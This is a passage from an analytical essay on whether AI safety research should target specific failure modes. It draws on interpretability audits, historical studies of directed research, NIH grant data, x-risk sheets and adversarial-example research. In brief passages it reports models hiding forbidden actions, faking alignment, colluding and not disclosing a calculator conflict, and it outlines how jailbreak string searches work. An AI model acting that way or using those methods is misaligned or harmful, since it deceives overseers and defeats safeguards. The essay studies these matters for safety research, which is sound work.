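The tool combines the training method of a sparse autoencoder, which learns by rebuilding activations, with the readable output of *LatentQA*. Sparse autoencoders came out of foundational work on superposition, and *LatentQA* was an attempt to make probes more expressive, so neither began as a remedy for one failure.

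After DeepMind's team had decided that sparse autoencoders deserved less investment, the researchers used that earlier method to help validate the targeted tool. In one audit, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to the answer. The graphs indicated that the model had drawn more heavily on its own earlier result than on the calculator's.

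A finding from open-ended research also served as a test case. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier discovered that a Claude model plans its rhymes, representing the word "rabbit" before it starts the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same plan in a newer model's descriptions. When they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and steered the model accordingly, the rhyme changed about half the time.

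This history shows that untargeted work contributed to the tool, but not that the tool would have been impossible without it. Researchers list related papers because they think the methods are similar, and only some of those papers may have given them the idea. Some of the most important ingredients came from outside interpretability. The verbaliser is a capable language model, and the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, a decades-old general method of learning by trial and error. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a very similar design, so the tool did not depend on a single team's insight. But Chalnev could have read the same earlier papers, so the design may still have depended on them.

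Lindsey's steering vector has a simpler history, and it makes the two aims harder to tell apart. Nanda and colleagues say the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. Nanda and his colleagues think this approach suits a team with excellent judgment and early access to new models, in which there is almost always something interesting to find, but they would not recommend it to most researchers.

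Another limitation of tracing, in interpretability as in other sciences, is that working backwards from a successful tool turns up only the untargeted research that led somewhere. To find out how often such research succeeds, someone would have to choose early interpretability projects without regard to their results and follow each one forward. They would then have to do the same for targeted projects that cost about as much.

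## What studies of science found about directed and undirected research

People on both sides of the argument over HRAD appealed to the history of science. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Daniel Dewey wrote that basic science seemed to have an outstanding record of uncovering important truths that were hard to predict. He cited Faraday and Maxwell on electromagnetism, and also Einstein, Nash and Turing. Nate Soares pointed to Shannon, Turing and Bayes as theorists whose work people later used.

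A list of successes can't show how often a kind of research succeeds, because people forget the failures. Suppose 1,000 untargeted projects produced ten famous results in total, and 100 targeted projects also produced ten. The two lists would look equally impressive, although a targeted project was ten times as likely to succeed.

People also choose the examples in hindsight, and can often describe them to suit either side. Turing invented his theoretical computer to answer a precise question, whether a mechanical procedure could settle which mathematical statements are provable. Shannon worked for a telephone company when he developed his theory of communication. Supporters of targeted research could cite both cases as evidence.

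Since the 1960s, several studies have tried to replace such lists with counts. Most compare directed research, which aims to solve a specified problem, with undirected research, which aims to extend knowledge. Much of their disagreement comes from defining these terms differently.

### Weapons and civilian inventions

The US Defense Department set up Project Hindsight in the 1960s to find out what its research spending had achieved. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile and a navigation satellite. They looked for technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked, and traced it back to "events". An event was the appearance of a new idea together with the work that first tested it.

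*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) classified 710 events, 91% as technology and 9% as science. Nearly 95% of the events were motivated by a recognised defence need. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of undirected research, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. About 70% of the events behind them were "non-mission" research, done for knowledge with no special regard for its application. The history of ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to computer memory in the early 1950s.

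The two studies reached opposite results partly because they looked back over different lengths of time. Hindsight ignored anything before 1945, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. In TRACES, 70% of an innovation's non-mission events had already happened 20 years before it appeared, compared with 38% of its mission-oriented events, so a shorter period would leave out a larger share of the non-mission events.

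If 70 of 100 events were non-mission, someone who looked back only 20 years would find 30% of those, or 21. They would also find about 19 of the other 30, if these all followed the mission-oriented pattern. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to about 53%. A shorter period therefore makes undirected research look less important, but the effect is far too small to explain a figure of 0.3%.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study counted. Hindsight compared new equipment with old, so it left out all the science that both had relied on. For example, it would not have counted Maxwell's equations as a contribution to a new radar, because the designers of the previous radar had used them too. Sherwin and Isenson recognised this, writing that undirected science seemed to reach engineers mainly as well-established theory, or through handbooks, textbooks and university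 courses. They added that their results did not call into question its value over 50 years or more. Hindsight's count is therefore almost no evidence against Dewey's example of Maxwell.

TRACES has the opposite weakness, because it covers inventions that were new in kind, which probably owe more to recent science than an improved missile does. It also stops when the invention appears, so it misses the engineering that came later. A different team classified the events for each invention, using less detailed rules than Hindsight's. Each study's conclusion also suited its sponsor's budget.

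Neither study can show how often research succeeds, because both began with technology that worked. Isenson, the army colonel who directed Hindsight, acknowledged in the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), that the teams had studied only research known to have been used. Between 2004 and 2006, Chait, Lyons and colleagues applied the same approach to four newer army systems, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter. All four had reached full-scale production, so this work has the same limitation.

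### How useful research stayed in touch with a problem

Isenson's report is more informative about how research came to be useful than about how much of it was undirected. He picked out four groups of scientific events as especially important because many weapons relied on them. These events led to information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and the transistor. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail what problems design engineers faced and where existing technology limited them.

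This complicates Soares's use of Shannon, the founder of information theory. The theory was general, as Soares said, and it helped with many systems its inventors did not have in mind. But according to Isenson, the field developed close to the people who would use it.

Isenson also found that aiming research at a specific application was not enough to predict that anyone would use the results. He thought it might matter more whether scientists knew which engineers needed their results and engineers knew which scientists were working on their problem. If he was right, a researcher who names a failure mode but never talks to the people building AI systems has done little to make the work useful.

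Some of the important scientific contributions came from people who disagreed with the recognised experts. In each case that Isenson's teams sampled, the researcher had broken with colleagues over which approach was worth pursuing, moved elsewhere and found new funding. Isenson concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding. This is weak support for discounting the experts' low opinion of HRAD, because the teams did not count the researchers who broke with their colleagues and turned out to be wrong.

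### The origins of clinical advances

Hindsight influenced policy beyond the military. In 1966, President Lyndon Johnson said of basic research that "the time has come to zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps worried that the government would apply lessons from weapons to medicine, and in 1976 they published their own study in *Science*.

Comroe and Dripps asked physicians and specialists to choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years. The list included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With the help of 144 consultants, Comroe and Dripps identified 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances needed to reach their present form. They then selected 529 key articles from the research behind that knowledge.

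Comroe and Dripps reported that 62% of the key articles described basic research, and people have often cited this figure to argue for more funding of basic research. But they counted research as basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, so a study of how a disease produces a symptom could be basic and still have a clear medical target. The better figure for undirected research is the 41% of key articles whose authors never suggested that their work had any bearing on human illness. The difference between the two figures implies that at least a fifth of the key articles were both basic and clinically oriented.

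Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that it was not repeatable. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose their physicians, and had not checked whether two people would classify the same article the same way. They also reported 529 key articles in their journal paper but 663 in their longer report.

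A more basic problem was deciding what knowledge was essential. Giving steroids to women at risk of premature labour helps the baby's lungs to mature. Doctors had known this for some time, but adopted the treatment widely only after researchers combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential to the advance, although it had nothing to do with lungs. If statistics counts, it is hard to exclude engineering or any other supporting subject.

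Grant and colleagues used citations instead of expert judgment. They collected articles from 1995 to 1999 on five advances in newborn care, found everything those articles cited, and kept the most-cited 5%. They repeated this until they had four generations of articles, reaching back about 17 years. Only 2–21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance.

Grant and his co-authors warned against reading too much into this result. A citation search is biased because researchers tend to stop citing a discovery once it is in the textbooks. In *Evaluating “payback” on biomedical research from papers cited in clinical guidelines*, Grant, Cottrell and colleagues found that the papers cited in 15 British guidelines had a median age of eight years, so a discovery that took 30 years to become useful would rarely appear among them.

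The 2003 study is good evidence that the 62% figure is unreliable, but poor evidence that the true figure is between 2% and 21%. The result depends on how many steps back a researcher goes, and nobody has a principled rule for when to stop.

### Following research grants forward

The alternative is to start with the research and see what became of it, so that projects that led nowhere are included. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) did this for 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007, nearly all of its grants from that period.

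Li and her colleagues found that 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, while 31% produced an article that a private company's patent later cited. They preferred the second measure because it can capture uses that the original researchers had nothing to do with, including uses against a different disease.

They then compared several kinds of grant. Half the grants were disease-oriented, meaning that software matched the summary of the project to at least one disease in a standard medical vocabulary. Private patents cited research from 35% of these grants and from 30% of the others. Other ways of separating applied from basic research made little difference either:

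| Comparison | Private patents of any kind | Patents on approved drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-oriented or not | 35% of grants against 30% | Similar in the end, but slower for grants without a disease |
| Patient-oriented or not | Almost identical | Patient-oriented grants level off sooner |
| Answering an NIH call for proposals, or the researcher's own idea | Similar | Slightly more for grants that answered a call |

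Among grants that did not target a disease, research on simple organisms was almost as likely to lead to a patent as research on more complex ones. Li and colleagues concluded that these results support neither people who question the value of basic research nor those who claim it has a much larger effect than applied research.

This is the best evidence of its kind because it has a denominator, but it has clear limits. Companies cite articles partly for legal reasons, so a citation does not prove that the article influenced the invention. The study also counts only articles that a patent cites directly. If a basic discovery led to a second article, and a patent cited only the second, the grant that funded the discovery gets no credit. This probably understates the value of basic research more than that of applied research.

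The comparison is not an experiment either. NIH reviewers had already picked these grants from a larger pool, and may have demanded more of proposals that named no disease. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, come closer to measuring cause and effect by using the NIH's funding rules to estimate how much private patenting results from its grants. But they estimate the effect of funding, not the effect of whether the funded research had a target.

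### What carries over to AI safety

The dispute over AI safety concerns research that targets no specific failure mode, and none of these studies defines undirected research in quite that way. MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, for example, addressed no specific failure but was meant to help people align AI.

| Study | What it treats as undirected | Would MIRI's work on logical uncertainty count? |
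|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | Work outside any larger programme that an agency with a mission coordinates | Probably not |
| TRACES | Work done without special regard for its application | No |
| Comroe and Dripps | Articles that never suggest a bearing on illness | Only articles that do not mention AI safety |
| Li and colleagues | Grants whose summaries match no disease | Yes, if a disease corresponds to a failure mode |

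By most of these definitions, MIRI's research was directed, which fits Soares's own account of it. The 70% from TRACES is therefore not evidence for MIRI's approach, and the 0.3% from Hindsight is not evidence against it, because both figures are about undirected research.

The comparison between disease-oriented grants and others is the closest to requiring that AI safety research target a specific failure mode. A biologist who studies how cells divide works in a field that matters for health, but need not name a disease the work will help cure. If the NIH figures carried over exactly, a funder with 100 grants split evenly between the two kinds could expect 32.5 of them to prove useful. If the funder required a named target for all 100, and could find enough equally good proposals, it could expect 35. This difference supports a slight preference for targeted work, but it is a poor reason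 to refuse everything else.

However, these figures may not apply to AI safety, because patents are a sign of useful inventions and AI safety researchers are trying to prevent a disaster. Doctors can measure prevention by counting the babies who survive after a new treatment or the children who no longer catch polio, but nobody can count extinctions that did not happen. An invention can also count as a success in these studies while making AI more dangerous. If decision theory had advanced AI capabilities, as Wei Dai feared, any resulting patents would have been counted as a benefit.

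The other fields also had years to put research to use. Hindsight's teams found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Li and her colleagues could follow their oldest grants for over 25 years. A study that stopped after five years would have missed many of the eventual uses. Little of the agent foundations research of the 2010s has reached a working AI system, but these delays make that weaker evidence against it than it may seem. However, safety research may be useless if it arrives after developers have built the systems it was meant to make safe, whereas a late cancer drug still helps later patients.

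Finally, engineers and doctors could test the researchers' work by firing missiles and running clinical trials, and the results showed when a theory did not work. The general research behind the transistor and information theory was tested this way and guided by people who knew what engineers needed. Interpretability researchers at AI companies now have both this testing and this guidance. MIRI had neither when it chose its problems in 2014, because nobody was designing the systems it was worried about.

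## How reviewers, funders and laboratories ask for a link to harm

Reviewers and funders usually have to judge safety research before anyone can test it on the systems it is meant for. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) designed a form to help with this, called an x-risk sheet, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.

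The form has 15 questions. Researchers first explain how their work could reduce the risk. They then list the hazards and failure modes it addresses directly and, separately, the contributing factors it affects indirectly. They also describe a future in which the work could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life, or do a lot of good in some other way. Four boxes cover likely weaknesses, such as results that depend on strong theoretical assumptions. Six questions concern the balance between making AI safer and making it more capable.

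### Direct hazards and contributing factors

The question about direct hazards would be enough under the strict form of the failure-mode requirement. Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask about indirect effects because they think it "simplistic" to expect all research to reduce risk directly. Older methods of analysing accidents trace a chain of events back to one root cause. In a complex system, several causes can reinforce each other, so an investigator who looks for a single chain will miss some of them.

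If the dials in a chemical plant are badly calibrated, operators learn to ignore them and may then miss a real warning. When a pipe bursts, better dials might have prevented this accident and many others, even though the dials did not burst the pipe. Similarly, people may start to ignore an AI system's estimates of its own uncertainty if these are unreliable. Hendrycks and Mazeika also count a developer's safety culture and the cost of safety features as contributing factors.

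This is a strong argument against the strict version of the requirement. It supports the general-understanding argument less, because researchers still have to say which factor they would affect. But the form is lenient in practice, because its examples of hazards include "unknown unknowns", which someone working on logical uncertainty could give as an answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika also state that no single answer settles whether work is relevant. The form can expose a weak argument, but a reviewer still has to recognise it as weak.

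### Two completed forms

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for a well-known paper by Madry and colleagues on adversarial training (here, training a network on slightly altered inputs that had fooled it).

The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* lists theoretical problems that the institute would like to fund. One suitable foundational project from the list is to find a theory of training dynamics that predicts, from a few measurable quantities, what a network will become as it learns. The answers for this project are illustrative and based on the institute's case for it.

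| Question | Adversarial training | Theory of training dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Which failures does it address directly? | An AI exploits flaws in the measure of success it has to maximise | A model develops a tendency to scheme during training |
| Which contributing factors does it affect? | The cost of safety features; how easily an attacker can fool monitoring tools | How well developers can monitor training |
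| What could it prevent? | An AI with power over people's lives finds a harmful way to score well | Developers finish training a dangerous model because they had no warning |
| Do the results rest on strong assumptions or lack tests on leading models? | No | Yes, at least at first |
| Does it cost a lot of performance? | Yes, it lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training more expensive | Probably not |
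| Could it make AI more capable? | Not this method | Probably, since developers could use the theory to train better models |

The theory does about as well as adversarial training on the questions about harm, but worse on testing. Hendrycks and Mazeika give untested solutions a relatively low expected value because deep learning has many plausible ideas. The theory might also speed up AI development, a concern on the form that the failure-mode requirement leaves out. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure general capability alongside safety. For example, image classifiers tend to get better at detecting unusual inputs as they get more accurate, so a better detection score may only show that the classifier has improved overall.

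The weakest step in the other column links altered images to an AI that exploits its measure of success. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the usual way of measuring small changes to an image may turn out to be irrelevant to that danger. Four years earlier, other researchers had questioned whether this way of measuring changes was relevant even to computer security.

### A field that had to justify its attackers

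An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make a model go wrong. Researchers discovered that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and many others then proposed defences. In the standard test, the attacker gets a random picture *x* with the correct label *y* and adds a change *δ*. The attacker wants to make the model's error, *L*, as large as possible while keeping the size of the change below a fixed limit, *ε*:

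maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ < *ε*

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers that used these rules, and asked who would really attack a system this way. The most common answer was a vandal who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. But the vandal could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because some blow down in the wind.

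Gilmer and his colleagues could not find a compelling case in which an attacker needed the change to be unnoticeable. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, and their viewers will put up with it. Spammers make their images from scratch.

A defence against the wrong attacker can also make a system less secure, because many of the proposed defences caused more errors on ordinary pictures. If a defence raises the ordinary error rate from 5% to 10%, an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong will need about 10 attempts on average instead of 20. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, thought the right trade-off depended on how often attackers would be present. For one defended model, he calculated that the defence was worthwhile only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

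In their critique, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence for a set of handwritten digits, a defence that nobody had broken under the standard rules. They let the attacker change the background freely, as long as the digit stayed readable, and the defence failed every time. When they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, they typically needed six attempts to fool the model.

They recommended that researchers either describe a realistic attacker, with at least one real system in mind, or give a different reason for their work. Goodfellow added that research on small changes could be useful basic science with later implications for security. The critique therefore allowed work without a realistic attacker, as long as researchers did not present it as a defence against one.

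### What happened when the attackers became realistic

The field has since turned to language models, which face real attackers. These attackers write jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and can use any text they like. This is much closer to what Gilmer and his colleagues wanted, though the arrival of language models probably did more to cause the shift than their critique did.

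Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Checking whether a classifier has called a cat a dog is easy, but people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers often let another language model decide, and many of these automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Meanwhile, the original problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

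That earlier work did help people attack language models. Researchers had learned to attack image classifiers by using the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. They adapted this to text by searching for strings that make a model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. The method is less effective on text because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Human experts still write better jailbreaks than automated searches find, but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that combined human-designed attacks with automated search and succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

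Researchers also learned from the earlier work to distrust reports of successful defences. By 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 defences were weaker than reported. Researchers learned to design an attack for each defence, and to suspect a mistake if a more powerful attacker did worse than a weaker one. Some defences for language models have since failed in the same way.

Not all of these lessons apply to language models. An attacker who can change a picture without limit should always be able to fool an image classifier, if only by replacing the picture. If a defence survived such an attacker, researchers knew the test was flawed. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so this check does not work there.

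Research that assumed an unrealistic attacker therefore produced useful methods of attack and evaluation, but few lasting defences. Nobody knows whether the field would have learned more by starting with realistic attackers, because researchers who now study them are struggling to measure progress.

Rando and colleagues see two good reasons for research on adversarial machine learning: to study real security problems or to advance scientific understanding. They want each paper to state its reason so that reviewers can judge it accordingly. For research aimed at scientific understanding, they recommend studying precisely defined sub-problems, even artificial ones. Schwinn and colleagues independently came to a similar view and suggest testing for copyright infringement and toxic language separately instead of combining them in one score.

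This seems a better rule for safety research than requiring every project to target a failure mode. A theorist would have to define the problem well enough for others to recognise progress, but would not have to invent an unlikely attacker. Funders would still have to decide how much to spend on research aimed at understanding.

### What laboratories and funders ask for now

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach, by Shah and colleagues, sorts dangers by type. For example, it separates deliberate misuse by people from misalignment, in which the AI acts against its developers' intentions. A researcher can use these types to connect a project to a class of failures without describing a particular disaster.

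Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* aims to identify work that researchers can do today and that developers will find useful for making their future systems safe. Members of Anthropic's alignment team described problems they considered important, and the company grouped them under open questions, such as how to measure whether a model is aligned.

Anthropic's list leaves some room for failures that nobody has foreseen. It includes anomaly detection, also proposed by ARC, which does not need examples of bad behaviour. Anthropic also recommends theoretical work, such as using game theory to study how groups of AI systems could go wrong even if each one is aligned.

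The UK AI Security Institute goes furthest in funding theory. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that offers researchers up to £1 million. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund then totalled about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

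According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, every project should aim to address one of two questions:

- How can people prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems attempt them?
- How can people design AI systems that do not attempt such actions?

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* also requires a well-defined problem and "pathways for impact". Impact can include further work on developing safe AI, so a theorist does not have to promise a finished safety tool.

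The UK AI Security Institute itself supplies much of the link to harm. Its learning theory agenda includes questions that involve no failure, such as why some batch sizes (the number of examples a network processes before each adjustment) work better than others. Alongside these questions, the institute briefly explains why the whole area matters. For training dynamics, the reason is that developers who could forecast when a model would become harmful could intervene before it did. Without a theory that allows such forecasts, the institute writes, developers are essentially proceeding by trial and error.

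This is the general-understanding argument tied to a class of failures. The link is easier to assess than the one Dewey asked MIRI for, because the institute writes it down before anyone applies. The agenda also addresses one of his main doubts, whether a theory of ideal reasoners could apply to real systems. The institute asks for mathematical guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware used for leading models, rather than about theoretical stand-ins such as Solomonoff induction.

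However, when a funder states the link to harm for a whole area, a project can fit the area but have little to do with the reason for funding it. Researchers could answer a question about batch sizes, for example, without learning anything about scheming. The institute's reviewers have to notice such projects.

### Techniques that fail together

A correct list of the failures a technique addresses does not show how much safety it adds beyond the techniques already in use. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines this by checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail.

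Many developers hope to combine several imperfect techniques, so that each catches what the others miss. Suppose that ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and that a catastrophe happens only if they all fail. The risk is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques all fail in the same circumstances. Even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would raise the risk to about 1%, roughly a hundred million times higher than if the failures were independent.

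Three of the techniques show how this affects the choice of research: training on human feedback, debate between AI systems in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which includes methods like Lindsey's steering vector.

| Could the technique fail if... | Human feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| developers are unwilling to pay much for safety? | No | Unclear | No |
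| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps? | Yes | Yes | No |
| models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned? | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude with each other? | No | Yes | No |
| training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general? | Yes | Yes | No |
| judging an answer is not much easier than producing one? | Yes | Yes | No |
| alignment training generalises in dangerous ways? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

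Debate would add more to representation engineering than human feedback would, even though human feedback avoids two of these weaknesses and debate clearly avoids only one. Representation engineering already avoids the two that human feedback avoids. Debate might expose a model that had learned to pretend before anyone applied representation engineering.

The comparison is tentative. A "yes" may mean a small risk or a large one, and nobody has shown that debate works in practice with leading models. The paper's text and summary table also disagree about whether deception and collusion could defeat iterated amplification. But the reasoning does not depend on any single entry. To judge how much a project would help, a reviewer must know which protections developers already have and when they would fail.

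This can also be a reason to fund theory. Six of the seven techniques could fail if alignment training generalises in dangerous ways, so a better account of how networks generalise might strengthen all six. Researchers could argue this without claiming that the account alone would prevent any failure.

### When research on existential risk becomes product safety

A researcher can name an existential risk on a form and still do work that a company would do for commercial reasons. In 2026, one critic warned that this happens when researchers turn concerns about superintelligent AI into experiments on today's language models. Researchers might start by asking how to control a system more intelligent than people and end up with a better way to monitor a chatbot. The monitoring is valuable, but companies already have a reason to pay for it because they need products safe enough to sell.

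The critic compared this to charities paying researchers to make self-driving cars safer because the charities feared what such cars might one day do. More people would buy the safer cars, which would help fund the next generation. If safety research speeds up AI adoption in the same way, it could lead to the feared systems sooner.

Anthropic and others have now seen models attack real computer systems and try to hide forbidden actions. This makes it hard to defend the part of the criticism that said current models are too inconsistent for experiments on deception to reveal much about future systems. Companies also have less incentive to look for failures that customers would never notice, such as a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. The same experiment can make a product safer and provide evidence about later systems.

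The warning does point to a gap in the x-risk sheet, which has no question about whether a company would pay for the work anyway. The answer would help a charity decide what to fund, though it would not show whether the work is relevant. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss neglected problems elsewhere in their paper, as a guide to what researchers should work on first.

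## How time pressure and AI-written proofs affect the choice

Safety research has to be ready before developers build the systems it is meant for, so a relevant project can still be a poor choice if it will finish too late. This concern applies most to theory, which tends to take longest. But AI systems have begun to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which could make some theoretical research much faster.

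### Why a deadline favours work with a known use

A researcher who wants to stop a model from lying about unfinished tasks can test an idea on today's models, and if it works, developers can use it soon afterwards. Someone with a new theory of reasoning still has to work out what it implies about neural networks and then turn that into a technique. Developers may gain little until that technique exists.

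Suppose, using invented numbers, that dangerously capable AI will arrive in 3 years (a 50% chance), 10 years (30%) or 20 years (20%). A targeted project that takes 2 years would be finished in time in every case, but a theory that takes 15 years would have only a 20% chance of being finished in time. To be worth as much on average, the theory would have to do five times as much good when it does arrive in time.

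| | Years until dangerous AI | Years the theory takes | Chance it is in time | How much more good it must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3, 10 or 20 | 15 | 20% | 5 times |
| A halt delays AI by ten years | 13, 20 or 30 | 15 | 50% | 2 times |
| AI doubles the speed of theory only | 3, 10 or 20 | 7.5 | 50% | 2 times |
| AI doubles the speed of all research | 1.5, 5 or 10 | 7.5 | 20% | 5 times |

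In this calculation, a ten-year halt in AI development helps the theory as much as doubling the speed of work on it. But speeding up that work doesn't help if AI development speeds up equally. The calculation leaves out partial results, which may be useful before a theory is complete.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, also favours ready-to-use techniques if AI arrives soon and slower strategies if it does not, but adds that delaying slow work can have drawbacks. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, it suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately should plan for AI to arrive soon, while funders may do more good by planning for about 2035. A funder could therefore have a reason to pay for theory, even though many individual researchers would not have the same reason to work on it.

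### MIRI's decision in 2024

In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas. In its strategy update for 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed soon enough unless policy gave researchers more time.

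MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team but increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separate group, but decided against both.

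This was a judgment about priority. The same announcement praised the team's "stellar work" on one of humanity's most crucial challenges. In the comments on MIRI (2024), someone familiar with the leadership's thinking called the team's existence "net-positive" but said the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally said the team had clearly been worthwhile at the time and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

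MIRI also did not conclude that researchers should target specific failures instead. It had begun a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, but by 2020 Soares considered that largely a failure too. MIRI thought most of the field's research avoided the hardest parts of the problem. Its decision is therefore evidence of how little time its leaders thought was left, but only weak evidence about which kind of safety research is better. One staff member disagreed with the overall strategy, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards.

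Losing an institution's support can slow research even if nobody thinks it is irrelevant. According to another commenter, a network called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former team members but received relatively little.

### Manheim's defence and the case for a halt

David Manheim called it premature to give up on mathematical safety research for lack of time. He argued that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, and that the technical deadline is short only if policy also fails. Even if people align the first human-level systems, they will need to align far more capable ones later. Policy and human oversight might keep the earlier systems in check for a decade or two, which would give slow research time to mature.

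Manheim also denied that theory diverts much talent or money from more urgent work. Many people who are good at mathematical safety research would be less suited to experiments on neural networks, and he did not think work on language models was badly short of money. This is a good reason for such people to continue with theory, but a weaker one for a theorist who could equally well work on ARC's estimates or the problems the UK AI Security Institute funds, which are more closely linked to existing networks.

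His last argument was that mathematical safety research is among the least likely to make AI more capable. One reader disagreed, having kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed useful for building more powerful systems.

A halt or slowdown in AI development would strengthen Manheim's case, since slow research gains the most from extra time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports growing hope, relatively speaking, that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Some readers of the June announcement therefore found it odd that MIRI was letting its theorists go. One pointed out that a delay is useful only if people use the time, and proposed maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment. By that measure, a two-year delay with research at full speed is worth as much as a ten-year delay with research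 at a fifth of that speed.

Soares and Yudkowsky would instead use the extra time to find ways to make people more intelligent, because they think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. One of the readers argued that even then, those more capable people would benefit from as much earlier research as possible. A halt would restore much of the value of slow theoretical work, but nobody can count on one.

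### Theorems that AI systems have proved

In September 2026, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, joined 24 other winners of the Fields Medal in stating that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many areas of mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes what happened that autumn:

- In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move and carries one of the million-dollar Millennium Prizes.
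- In October, OpenAI released more than 700 results at once.
- On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

Expert forecasters had recently given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

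Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. His attempt at a version for people to read passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet know what new ideas the proof contains.

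An unreadable proof would be enough for some safety research. If a theorem guaranteed that a system could not take a certain harmful action, developers could rely on it without understanding the proof, provided that its assumptions held. An unreadable proof would not be enough for supporters of the general-understanding argument, who want designers to be less confused about reasoning. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, warns that human understanding of mathematics could stall even as AI becomes superhuman at it, though he thinks mathematicians can avoid this by changing their institutions. The new systems may therefore produce theorems for agent foundations much faster than they produce the understanding that the research was meant to provide.

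### When proofs are cheap

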